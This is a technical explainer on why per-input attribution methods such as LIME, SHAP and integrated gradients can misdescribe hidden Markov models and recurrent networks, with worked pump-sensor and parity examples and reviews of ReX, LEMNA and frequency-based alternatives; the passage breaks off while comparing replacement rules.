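# Explaining hidden Markov models and recurrent networks: where methods that treat inputs independently fail, and what can replace them

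## Sequence models and explanations that score each input

A sequence model reads observations in order and carries information from each step to the next. Hidden Markov models and recurrent neural networks are two of the main kinds, and people apply them to speech, heart signals, share prices and animal movements. Explanation methods help people find out why a model gave a particular output. The best-known ones score each input by how much it contributed to that output.

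Researchers designed most of these methods for images or tables and later applied them to sequences. In a sequence model, an observation affects the output through the model's internal state, so its effect depends on the observations before it and sometimes on those after it. One number per input may not be able to describe such a model, and the usual ways of computing that number may not make sense for it.

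A water pump has a temperature sensor that reports once an hour. One morning it reads 40, 41, 55, 56, 57 and 57 °C, and a model must estimate the probability that the pump is blocked at the time of the sixth reading. An entry is the value of one variable at one time step, so this series has six entries. With an hourly pressure sensor on the same pump, it would have twelve.

### Hidden Markov models and filtering

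A hidden Markov model (HMM) assumes that a process is always in one of a fixed number of states, which can't be observed directly, and that each state produces observations with its own probabilities. For the pump, the states might be "clear" and "blocked". *Variance-Reduced Stochastic Optimization for Efficient Inference of Hidden Markov Models* (Sidrow, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) fitted such models to movement data from suction-cup tags on eight killer whales. In such studies, the hidden state is typically what the animal is doing.

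Three sets of probabilities define the model. The initial probability $\pi_i$ is the chance that the process starts in state $i$. The transition probability $a_{ij}$ is the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ in one time step. The emission probability $e_j(y)$ is the chance of observing $y$ while in state $j$ (a density, if $y$ is a continuous measurement). *A Review of Hidden Markov Models and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khalifa, Mandic and Sejdić, 2020) describes the model as a procedure that generates data by drawing a first state, drawing an observation from that state, moving to the next state, and repeating the last two steps.

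A hidden Markov model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each observation depends only on the state that produced it. These assumptions don't make the observations independent of one another. A reading of 55 °C makes "blocked" more likely, and blocked pumps tend to stay blocked, so another high reading becomes more likely too. The observations are independent only given the states, which are hidden.

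Filtering means computing the probability of the current hidden state from the observations so far. It proceeds in two moves. The predict move takes the previous step's probabilities and pushes them through the transition probabilities, which gives an expectation before the new observation arrives. The update move multiplies the expected probability of each state by the chance that this state would produce the new observation, and then rescales so that everything sums to one. Writing $p_t(j)$ for the probability of state $j$ given the observations $y_1,\dots,y_t$:

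$$p_t(j)=\frac{e_j(y_t)\,\sum_i a_{ij}\,p_{t-1}(i)}{\sum_k e_k(y_t)\,\sum_i a_{ik}\,p_{t-1}(i)}$$

The inner sum computes the prediction, and the multiplication by $e_j(y_t)$ and the division update it. At the first time step, the initial probabilities replace the prediction. Hameedi (2026), in *From Exponential to Polynomial*, writes the prediction and update as separate equations for a model of financial volatility. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses the same recursion to track how reliable a language model's reasoning is.

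In the pump example, the first two readings were ordinary, so the filter assigns a high probability to "clear" before the third reading. That reading, 55 °C, is rare in a clear pump and common in a blocked one, so the probability of "blocked" jumps. The final reading, 57 °C, is on its own at least as good a sign of a blockage, but it adds little because the earlier readings have already brought the probability close to 1.

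How far a reading moves the probability also depends on how well it distinguishes between the states. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Nonlinear Filtering*, Kutschireiter, Surace and Pfister (2019) give the example of an HMM with two states and a sensor that reports the wrong one with probability $\delta$. If $\delta$ is one half, each reading is equally likely in both states, so the update leaves the predicted probability unchanged. As $\delta$ falls from one half towards zero, a single reading can move the probability further from the filter's prediction.

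Besides filtering, people use HMMs for other calculations. A second pass, backward through the series, gives the probability of each past state given the later readings as well. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path of states. An explanation must specify which of these outputs it explains, because the fifth reading does not affect the filtered probability at step four but does affect the probability that the backward pass assigns to that step.

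### Recurrent networks, gates and finite state machines

A recurrent neural network (RNN) also carries a state forward, but the state is a vector of numbers with no assigned meaning. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, give the simple version in two equations:

$$h_t=\sigma(W_x x_t+W_h h_{t-1}+b),\qquad \hat y_t=\mathrm{softmax}(W_y h_t+b_y)$$

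Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, the $W$s are weight matrices learned in training, and $b$ and $b_y$ are constant offsets. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. An early input can affect a late output only through the hidden states between them.

The HMM filter has the same form, combining a vector of numbers, $p_{t-1}$, with a new observation to give $p_t$. For explanation, the important difference is that every number in $p_t$ is the probability of a defined state, while a single number in $h_t$ need not stand for anything. RNNs lose this direct interpretation but gain capacity. Lipton and colleagues point out that even $N$ nodes that could only be on or off would allow $2^N$ different hidden states, whereas an HMM needs a transition table whose size is the square of its number of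 states.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an RNN with an extra internal state $s_t$ and three gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous hidden state, that multiplies something else and so lets it through or holds it back. With $u_t$ for the new candidate content and $\odot$ for multiplication number by number,

$$s_t=f_t\odot s_{t-1}+i_t\odot u_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(s_t)$$

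The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new content enters the internal state, the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much old content remains, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the state appears in $h_t$. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the design in 1997, mainly because the training signal in simple RNNs tends to shrink toward zero over many steps. The forget gate followed in 2000. One observation can close the forget gate and erase what an earlier observation contributed, so the importance of the third reading may depend on the fifth.

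A finite state machine is the simplest relative of both HMMs and RNNs. It is in exactly one of finitely many states at any time, and a fixed table determines the next state from the current state and the incoming symbol. For example, a machine that accepts the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on starts in a state $q_0$, moves to $q_1$ on reading a, and returns to $q_0$ on reading b. Any other symbol sends it to a rejecting state that it cannot leave. The Markov chain in an HMM is a finite state machine that moves at random and needs no input. An RNN also computes its next state from its current state and the incoming symbol, but it has no short table that a person could read. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) writes the RNN's update as $h_{i+1}=f(h_i,w_{i+1})$, where $h_i$ is the current state and $w_{i+1}$ is the incoming symbol.

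### How attribution methods compute a score

An attribution score represents how much an entry, or a group of entries, contributed to one prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of these scores, one per entry, relative to a baseline, which is an input that represents the absence of whatever the scores should explain. For a series with several variables, the scores form a grid with time along one side and variables along the other.

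According to *From XAI to Stories* (2026), SHAP and LIME are the two most widely adopted techniques for explaining a finished model from outside. LIME is the easier to picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat the model $F$ as a black box and fit a simple model $g$ that imitates it near one input. For the pump, LIME would give each of the six readings an on/off switch. It flips switches at random, puts some stand-in value wherever a switch is off, and runs the model on each altered series. Altered series that stay closer to the original get a larger weight. LIME then chooses

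$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;L(F,g,w_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $L$ is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of $F$ and $g$ on the altered series, $w_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the input $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In the standard version $g$ is linear and uses at most $K$ inputs, and its coefficients are the attribution scores. A simple imitation like $g$ is called a surrogate.

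Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model does, whether or not people find it plausible. The mismatch between surrogate and model can be measured on the altered inputs. For time series, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) adds in a review of the field that "close" could mean close in time or having similar past values, and that these two meanings pick out different neighbourhoods.

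SHAP starts from a problem in game theory, how to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed jointly. The Shapley value, from 1953, lets the players join the team one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order of arrival. With entries as players and $N$ as the set of all $d$ entries, the score of entry $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

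The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the entries in $S$ are known. The bracket is how much adding entry $i$ to $S$ changes that output, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the entries in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The scores add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction with nothing known.

The only part of this formula left to choose is $v$. Most models cannot run on a series with missing entries, so a replacement rule must fill them in with one of three things: a fixed baseline value, values drawn independently of the entries kept (the interventional value), or values drawn given the entries kept (the conditional value). Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) present these as three variants of SHAP in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. The variants can give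 different scores for the same prediction.

The number of groups doubles with each added input. Six readings make only 64 groups, but a day of hourly readings from three sensors has 72 entries and about $4.7\times10^{21}$ groups. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), puts the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 inputs. With more inputs, practitioners estimate the Shapley values. The popular estimator KernelSHAP samples groups and fits a weighted linear model to the results, much as LIME does. Its weights are chosen so that a fit over all groups would return exactly the Shapley values.

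Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed it for every pixel of an image in a single backward pass and displayed the result as a saliency map. The same calculation on an RNN gives a map over time steps and variables. It takes little compute, but it is known to miss inputs that matter when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $F(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Much the same happens in a pump model whose predicted probability of a blockage is already close to 1, where small changes to the readings behind that prediction may hardly change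 the output.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the flat function this correctly gives 1. The scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. They also depend on the baseline, which Sarpong and Commey show with the product $x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$ each input scores one half, but with $(1,0)$ the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both results are correct because each compares the point with a different baseline. In the pump example, a baseline of 40 °C throughout would give the first reading a score of exactly zero, since $x_1-x'_1=0$, even if the model relies on that ordinary reading to recognise the later jump.

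Methods in all three families explain one prediction at a time. To explain a whole model, researchers usually collect many of these explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues select a small, varied set of predictions for a person to review. Marzouk and colleagues define a global Shapley value as the average of an input's scores over the data, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Sequences are harder to combine because they differ in length and their positions do not line up. The third hour of one pump's record may not correspond to the third hour of another's, whereas "age" means the same thing for every patient in a table.

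### Three things that "feature-independent" can mean

Critics often object that these methods treat the inputs as independent. This objection covers three separate faults, and a method can have one without the others.

*Ignoring dependence in the data.* The method builds its altered inputs as if each entry could take any value regardless of its neighbours. Suppose it replaces the pump's fourth reading with a typical value from the sensor's history, so the series becomes 40, 41, 55, 40, 57, 57. If no real pump cools by fifteen degrees in an hour and heats up again in the next, this is an off-distribution input, meaning a sequence that the real process would never or almost never produce. The score then depends on the model's response to something outside its training data. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) criticises many attribution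 techniques for using perturbations that fail to preserve dependence over time and between sensors.

Occlusion is the simplest example of scoring each entry alone. It replaces one entry, records the change in the output, and restores the entry before moving to the next. If it replaces any one of the pump's four high readings, the other three still indicate a blockage, so the output would barely change. All four could therefore score close to zero, although together they decide the prediction. More realistic replacements do not help, since replacing a reading with 56 °C, a plausible value, would change the output even less.

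*Adding up separate effects.* Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, define an additive explanation as one of the form

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if entry $i$ is present and 0 if it is not. They show that LIME and several other methods share this form with SHAP. Such an explanation has no term for two entries acting together. The product $x_1x_2$ and the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ both receive scores of one half and one half at $(1,1)$ from a zero baseline, yet in the product neither input has any effect without the other.

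SHAP avoids scoring each entry alone, but in practice it usually ignores dependence between entries. The Shapley formula measures the effect of adding an entry to every possible group of the others. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value, which respects dependence in the data. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, their derivation then replaces them with averages that disregard the known entries, a step they label "assume feature independence". These averages give the interventional value, which, according to Marzouk and colleagues, is what KernelSHAP and its counterpart for decision trees, TreeSHAP, typically compute. The conditional and interventional values agree when the inputs are independent, but neighbouring readings from one sensor almost never are.

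| Method | Ignores dependence in the data | Scores each entry alone | Adds up separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one entry at a time, fixed stand-in | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain gradient | Redraws nothing; moves one entry with the rest fixed | Yes | Only for very small changes |
| LIME, standard form | Yes | No | Yes |
| SHAP with interventional values | Yes | No | Yes |
| SHAP with conditional values | No | No | Yes |
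| Integrated gradients | Yes, at points between baseline and input | No | Yes |

Papers that criticize methods for treating inputs as independent are often unclear about whether they mean the altered data or the scoring. *L2GTX* (2026) objects that many adaptations of LIME and SHAP treat time steps as independent features, and *TIMING* (2025) objects that conventional methods treat observations as independent; either phrase could refer to either fault. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) says that in the grids produced by gradient methods, including integrated gradients, "each cell is scored independently". This is true of the grid, which has no structure linking its cells, but not of the calculation in integrated gradients, which changes every input at once. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time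 Series Explanations* (2026) criticizes the format more directly, noting that gradient and perturbation methods both produce a single number for each variable at each time step.

The two problems need different fixes. Redrawing the pump's missing readings to fit the ones kept avoids impossible series, and testing readings in groups can detect the joint effect of the four whose individual effects are masked by the others. A version of SHAP that does both still returns only a score for each of the six readings and the sum of those scores.

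## Checking whether a score per input can describe the prediction

A score for each of the pump's six readings can't show that two readings matter only in combination, that their order matters, or that the model responds to a property of the whole series, such as the frequency of a vibration. When a prediction depends on one of these, calculating the scores more accurately doesn't help.

### Interaction and the parity example

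Suppose a finite state machine reads four bits and outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd. It has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. The machine has just read 1011 and output 1.

To find the Shapley values, let $v(S)$ be the average output when the bits in $S$ are known and the rest are random, which *Additive Models Explained* (2025) treats as the standard choice. The bits are independent, so the interventional and conditional values agree. With no bits known, the average output is 0.5. With one, two or three bits known it is still 0.5, because any unknown bit makes odd and even equally likely. Only the fourth bit settles the matter. In every order of arrival, then, the last bit adds 0.5 and the other three add nothing. Each bit comes last in a quarter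 of the orders, so every bit gets

$$\phi_i=\frac{1-0.5}{4}=0.125$$

This includes the 0 in second place. All eight strings with an odd number of ones get these same four scores, and the eight with an even number get −0.125 for every bit. A reader who already knows the output learns only that all four bits count equally.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) derives the same even split for any number of inputs $d$. If the prediction differs from its average only when all the inputs are known, each input scores $f(x)/d$, even if one has a much larger value than the others. The paper calls the Shapley value "conceptually limited for non-additive models", including when the inputs are independent and the replacement rule makes no difference. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley value takes the effect that arises only from a group of inputs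 acting together and divides it equally among them.

The even split can mislead in less extreme cases too. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at the point $(1,1,1)$, with independent inputs that average zero. All three inputs score 1, even though setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 2 and setting either of the others to zero lowers it to 1. The paper proposes scoring $x_2$ and $x_3$ as one group.

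Shapley values still do better here than measures that look at each input separately. If an output is 1 only when exactly one of two random bits is 1, it is statistically independent of either bit alone. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) trained a tree-based classifier on this problem, and its built-in importance measure gave all the weight to one bit. Shapley values gave both bits the same score.

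According to a theorem by Lundberg and Lee, as restated by Sarpong and Commey, Shapley values are the only additive explanation that meets three conditions once the value function is fixed. The scores must add up to the prediction, an input that equals its stand-in must score zero, and an input that contributes at least as much in a second model must score at least as high there. The theorem assumes that the explanation is additive, so it can't show that an additive explanation describes the model. The parity scores add up to the prediction, since 0.5 plus four times 0.125 is 1. But when only three bits are known, adding their scores to 0.5 gives 0.875, while the true average output is 0.5.

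A linear surrogate has the same problem. Suppose LIME switches a bit off by flipping it, so that its on/off patterns produce all sixteen strings. If every string has the same weight, the best linear approximation of the machine is the constant 0.5. All four slopes are zero because, whichever value a bit takes, half of the strings with that value have output 1.

LIME's usual weighting by closeness changes the slopes. If each flip divides a string's weight by three, every slope is 0.125. If each flip divides it by nine, every slope is 0.512, and the slopes approach 1 as the neighbourhood shrinks further. These slopes correctly reflect that flipping any single bit changes the output, but the surrogate fails as soon as two bits change. With the ninefold weighting, it predicts about 0.91 for the original string, 0.40 after one flip and −0.11 after two, while the machine outputs 1, 0 and 1. The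 size of the scores also depends on the width of the neighbourhood, which the user chooses.

By contrast, the machine's two states and its rule for moving between them explain every output completely, for strings of any length. An explanation of this example can be simple, but it must describe what happens to the state.

### Adding scores for pairs and larger groups

One remedy is to extend the list with scores for groups of inputs. For a pair, the Shapley interaction index measures how far the effect of adding both inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects:

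$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

It then takes a weighted average of this difference over all groups $S$ of the other inputs. In the parity example, the difference is 0.5 when $S$ contains both remaining bits and zero otherwise. The group with both bits has a weight of one third, so each of the six pairs scores about 0.167.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that these indices no longer add up to the prediction. The four single scores and six pair scores total 1.5, but the prediction is only 0.5 above the average. *Faith-Shap* also explains that the usual conditions no longer single out one correct set of scores once interactions are included. Researchers have to add further conditions and decide how large the groups of inputs may be.

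*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which include interactions among up to $n$ inputs and do add up. For parity with $n=2$, each pair keeps its score of 0.167, but each single bit's score changes from 0.125 to −0.125. Both are correct, because the meaning of a single score depends on which interactions are scored separately. The n-Shapley values are still wrong for partial information, since they imply an average output of 0.375 when one bit is known, and the true value is 0.5.

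In general, these values give an exact account only when $n$ equals the number of inputs. For parity, the only nonzero term is 0.5, for all four bits together. Such a term is hard to find in a longer series. A day of hourly readings from three sensors has 72 entries, which form 2,556 pairs and more than a million groups of four.

### Order, and the ReX experiments

*ReX* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) describes an LSTM sentiment classifier that labelled "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. Anchors, a method that searches for a rule sufficient to make the model give the same output on similar inputs, returned the same rule for both sentences, that the sentence contains "never" and "fails". The rule omits the distance between the two words, which are next to each other in the first sentence and far apart in the second.

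LIME had a similar problem with "Bob is not a bad boy", which a second model classified as positive. LIME gave high positive scores to both "not" and "bad". A reader could reasonably conclude that the model would also classify "Bob is a bad boy" as positive, but it classified that sentence as negative.

ReX modifies existing methods in two places and leaves their fitting algorithms alone. First, it extends the conditions that an explanation can use. Ordinary LIME and Anchors only have conditions of the form "the fifth word is unchanged". ReX adds conditions about position, such as

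$$\text{there are } i,j \text{ with } z_i\approx x_k,\quad z_j\approx x_l,\quad j-i\ge m$$

where $x$ is the original input and $z$ is an altered one. In words, the altered input contains something like the original's $k$-th and $l$-th elements, with the second at least $m$ places after the first. The comparison can also be an equality or an upper limit. For the first exam sentence the rule becomes "never" followed by "fails" at a distance of exactly 1, and for the second the distance is at least 2. Other conditions concern the absolute position of one word. "He could solve only the problem" came out as negative, and the rule was that "only" appears in second place or later.

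ReX's other change is in how it alters the inputs. An ordinary method replaces some words and leaves the others where they are, so "never" and "fails" stay the same distance apart in every sample that contains both. No fitting algorithm can learn the effect of distance from such samples. ReX also deletes elements and swaps pairs of them, which varies the length and order of the input.

When ReX extends LIME or Kernel SHAP, the explanation is still a sum of scores, but some scores belong to relations between words. For "Bob is not a bad boy", the highest positive score went to "not" coming before "bad", and each word on its own scored negative. ReX only covers relations between two elements, partly because people find larger ones hard to understand, so it couldn't express four-bit parity either.

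In the version published at AAAI in 2025, Liu and Zhang tested explanations of five sentiment models on 1,821 sentences and also explained an RNN that detects anomalies in heart recordings. For LIME and Kernel SHAP they measured accuracy, the share of altered inputs that the surrogate and the model assign to the same class. For Anchors they measured coverage, the share of altered inputs that satisfy the rule, and precision, the share of those for which the model gives its original output.

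| Explanation | Measure | Sentiment LSTM: plain | Sentiment LSTM: with ReX | Anomaly RNN: plain | Anomaly RNN: with ReX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Accuracy | 58.47% | 75.09% | 62.30% | 80.10% |
| Kernel SHAP | Accuracy | 63.64% | 86.10% | 62.90% | 77.40% |
| Anchors | Coverage | 1.87% | 10.77% | 4.60% | 8.70% |
| Anchors | Precision | 84.74% | 86.48% | 90.40% | 89.10% |

The gains on the other sentiment models varied. For Llama 2, a large language model, LIME's accuracy rose only from 54.35% to 62.68%. Liu and Zhang also tested the two kinds of position condition separately with LIME. Each improved the fit, and using both improved it more.

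The choice of test samples probably explains part of the gain. In the 2022 version, Liu and Zhang scored every method on 10,000 altered inputs per original, all generated with ReX's own deletions and swaps. Plain LIME and Anchors had built their explanations without such inputs. The 2025 version defines its measures over samples from "the perturbation model" but doesn't specify whether this is the plain or the extended model. Its coverage figures for the anomaly detector match those from 2022, which suggests that it used the same kind of samples, although the precision figures changed.

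If so, the test put the plain methods at a large disadvantage. Their conditions, as the 2025 version defines them, check whether the word in a given place is unchanged. Deleting the first word of a sentence moves every later word one place forward, so nearly all of these conditions fail even though most of the sentence remains. The results are good evidence that ReX better predicts what a model does when words disappear or change places, but weaker evidence that plain LIME misdescribes the model on sentences of the original length. Scoring the plain and ReX versions on both kinds of sample would test these two claims separately.

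The evidence for sensor data is thin. The heart dataset had only nine anomalous recordings to explain, and the explanations could use only the 20 time steps before each anomaly. For one recording, the plain rule listed eight data points, while ReX's rule needed two points with at least three others between them. The method altered the recordings by adding random noise to each value separately and by deleting or swapping data points, so it may have created signals that no heart could produce. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that realistic alterations are hard to find in some domains, such as share prices.

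A user study also tested whether the explanations help people. Nineteen computer science students saw five sentences with the LSTM's outputs and the two kinds of Anchors rule, and then predicted the LSTM's output on ten new sentences for each. With plain rules, they made a prediction 43.9% of the time and were right in 48.3% of those cases, about as good as a coin toss. With ReX's rules, they made one 68.8% of the time and were right in 87.3% of those cases. The new sentences again came from ReX's alterations, and in 24.8% of all answers, students used a plain rule on a sentence of a different length, to which it did not strictly apply. This makes the comparison less even, but the mistake is realistic, since a list of words doesn't show that the rule holds only for sentences of one length.

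### LEMNA and neighbouring inputs

An older method treated the dependence between neighbouring inputs as something to build into the surrogate. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, explained two kinds of security model, a malware classifier and a detector that finds where functions begin in compiled software. The second was an RNN that read the program's bytes in sequence. *LEMNA* creates altered inputs in the same way as LIME, but fits a mixture of $K$ linear models to them instead of one:

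$$g(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\beta_k^{\top}x,\qquad \sum_{j=2}^{d}\bigl|\beta_{k,j}-\beta_{k,j-1}\bigr|\le C\ \text{ for each } k$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of the $k$-th linear model and $\beta_k$ contains its coefficients. Several linear models together can follow a curved boundary between classes that a single one can't. The constraint on the right, the fused lasso, limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring inputs can differ, so neighbours tend to get similar scores. In a review containing "not worth the price", for example, the whole phrase may get high scores instead of the word "not" alone. After the fit, LEMNA picks the linear model that best matches the explained model near the input sequence and ranks the individual inputs by its coefficients.

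LEMNA's error in imitating the two kinds of model was about a tenth of LIME's. When Guo and colleagues removed the five inputs that LEMNA ranked highest, no more than 25% of the test cases kept their original label. So the method found inputs that mattered in an RNN. But the user still receives one score per input, and these scores show only one part of the mixture that, as a whole, produces the good fit.

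The fused lasso also makes an assumption about the explanation rather than the data, namely that neighbouring inputs matter to a similar degree. In the pump series, the important event is the jump from 41 to 55 °C. The two readings may have opposite effects on a model that relies on this jump, but the fused lasso would pull their scores together. It doesn't make the altered inputs realistic, and it can't express the difference between "never fails" and the same two words further apart.

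### Properties of the whole series

A wave that repeats once a second and a wave that repeats four times a second can pass through exactly the same values, so no single measurement shows which wave it came from. If a model classifies waves by frequency, its result depends on all the time steps together.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, studied this in ten experiments on simulated series made from sine waves and noise. In four experiments, the class depended on a shapelet, a short distinctive stretch that took up a fifth of the series and appeared at the start, in the middle, at the end or in a random place. In the other six, the class depended on a latent feature, meaning a property of the underlying wave: its frequency, amplitude or phase shift (how far the wave is shifted in time). They tested each property once with a single sine wave and once with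 ten.

They trained six classifiers: three LSTM variants and three models based on convolutions, which apply the same small filter all along the series. They explained the classifiers with integrated gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT, a relative of the gradient methods, then inspected the resulting heat maps and scored them numerically. The maps were much less useful when the class depended on a latent feature than when it depended on a shapelet. The earlier workshop paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, calls this a "systematic failure". The later study added a real predictive maintenance dataset with known latent patterns.

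What the failure shows depends on how accurate the classifier is. *What about the Latent Space?* reports that the plain LSTM classified only 51.6% of the phase-shift cases correctly, barely better than chance, while the ordinary convolutional network classified 96.3% correctly. If an LSTM has not learned to recognise phase shifts, an explanation method has nothing to find. The LSTM reached 97.5% on frequency and 99.8% on amplitude, so uninformative maps in those cases do count against the explanations.

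The problem is easier to see in a model with a known mechanism. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small classifier by hand to separate waves of around 1 Hz from waves of around 4 Hz. One of its filters passes only frequencies below 2.5 Hz, the other passes only those above, and the model measures how much signal comes out of each. Integrated gradients over time satisfied the method's definition and added up correctly, but they highlighted points at regular intervals, which made it hard to tell what the model was doing. When Kechris and colleagues computed scores for frequencies instead, only the 1 Hz component stood out for one class and only the 4 Hz component for the other, matching how they had built the model.

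The model doesn't need retraining for this. Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Explanation Space*, take a reversible transformation $T$, such as the Fourier transform, which converts a series into the strengths and phases of its frequencies. They put its inverse in front of the trained model $F$:

$$F'(z)=F\bigl(T^{-1}(z)\bigr),\qquad z=T(x)$$

The new model $F'$ gives the same outputs as the old one but takes frequencies as input, so any existing attribution method can score the frequencies. Another of their transformations replaces each value after the first with its difference from the previous one. The pump series becomes 40, 1, 14, 1, 1, 0, so the jump is now a single input, 14, which can get its own score. An explanation with fewer large scores may be easier to interpret, as Rezaei and Liu assume, but it isn't necessarily faithful to the model.

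*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) computes frequency scores differently, by masking random sets of frequencies and recording how the output changes. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) criticises this method for needing many samples and often producing noisy maps. FLEXtime, a successor to FreqRISE, learns which frequency bands to keep, but it assumes that the frequencies stay the same throughout the series, so it would not show when a pump starts to vibrate differently.

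All of these methods require the user to guess which property matters. They are also still additive, so a model that reacts only when two frequencies occur together causes the same problem as $x_2x_3$. When heat maps are unreadable and the user doesn't know which transformation to try, Schröder and colleagues recommend looking at a counterfactual, a similar series that the model puts in the other class. In their experiments, comparing the original series with its counterfactual correctly showed the differences in amplitude and phase shift.

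### When a list of scores is enough

Defenders of attribution scores can reply that parity is an extreme case and that many predictions are nearly additive for inputs close to the one being explained. Some are exactly additive. If an LSTM has learned to add and subtract the numbers it reads, one score per number explains its output. Likewise, if a pump could never change from clear to blocked or back, each reading would add a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) of a blockage, whatever the other readings were. The probability would not be additive, because it levels off near 0 and 1, so the log-odds are worth trying before giving up on a list of scores.

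A user can test whether a particular prediction is close enough to additive. The simplest test is to compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's on altered inputs that the surrogate was not fitted to. A constant prediction is a useful baseline. In the parity example, the linear surrogate explains none of the variation in the machine's output when all strings have equal weight, 5% with the threefold weighting and 45% with the ninefold weighting. A figure from one neighbourhood could therefore make the surrogate look much better or worse than it is.

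The test detects only the kinds of change that the altered inputs contain. If none of them changes the order, even a surrogate that fits perfectly doesn't show whether order matters. Testing whether the timing of the pump's temperature jump matters requires series in which the jump comes earlier or later.

A more direct test looks for interactions between pairs. Write $x_{-i}$ for the input with entry $i$ altered and $x_{-ij}$ for the input with both $i$ and $j$ altered. Then

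$$I_{ij}=F(x)-F(x_{-i})-F(x_{-j})+F(x_{-ij})$$

is zero if the two effects simply add up. For the parity machine, with flipped bits as the alteration, it is $1-0-0+1=2$ for every pair, the largest value possible for outputs between 0 and 1. Adding pairwise terms to the equally weighted surrogate would miss this completely, because their best coefficients are also zero. The difference arises because $I_{ij}$ keeps the other two bits at their actual values, while the surrogate averages over them.

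Small pairwise values don't rule out larger interactions. Suppose two high readings are enough for the pump model to detect a blockage, and a run contains four. Altering any one or two of them still leaves enough high readings for detection, so every $I_{ij}$ among them is close to zero. Altering all four at once reveals their joint effect. If that effect is far from the sum of the individual changes, the run needs its own score.

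## Choosing what replaces a removed observation

Shapley values and tests for joint effects both depend on a replacement rule, which supplies values to replace the readings that a method removes. Two reasonable rules can lead to different conclusions about whether a reading mattered at all.

### The three rules as formulas

Let $F$ be the model, $x$ the series to explain, $S$ the set of entries that the method keeps and $\bar S$ the set that it removes. With $x'$ for a baseline series and $Z$ for a series drawn at random from the data, the three value functions are

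$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fixed baseline:}\quad & v(S)=F(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\\
\text{interventional:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x_S,\,Z_{\bar S})\bigr]\\
\text{conditional:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x_S,\,Z_{\bar S})\mid Z_S=x_S\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Papers also call interventional values marginal, off-manifold or random-baseline values, and conditional values observational or on-manifold values.

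Suppose a method removes the fourth reading from the pump series 40, 41, 55, 56, 57, 57. If the baseline is 40 °C at every time step, the method runs the model once, on 40, 41, 55, 40, 57, 57. The interventional rule replaces the fourth reading with fourth readings from randomly chosen past records and averages the model's outputs. If the pump was usually clear, most of these replacements are also close to 40. The conditional rule uses only fourth readings that fit the other five, which are about 56.

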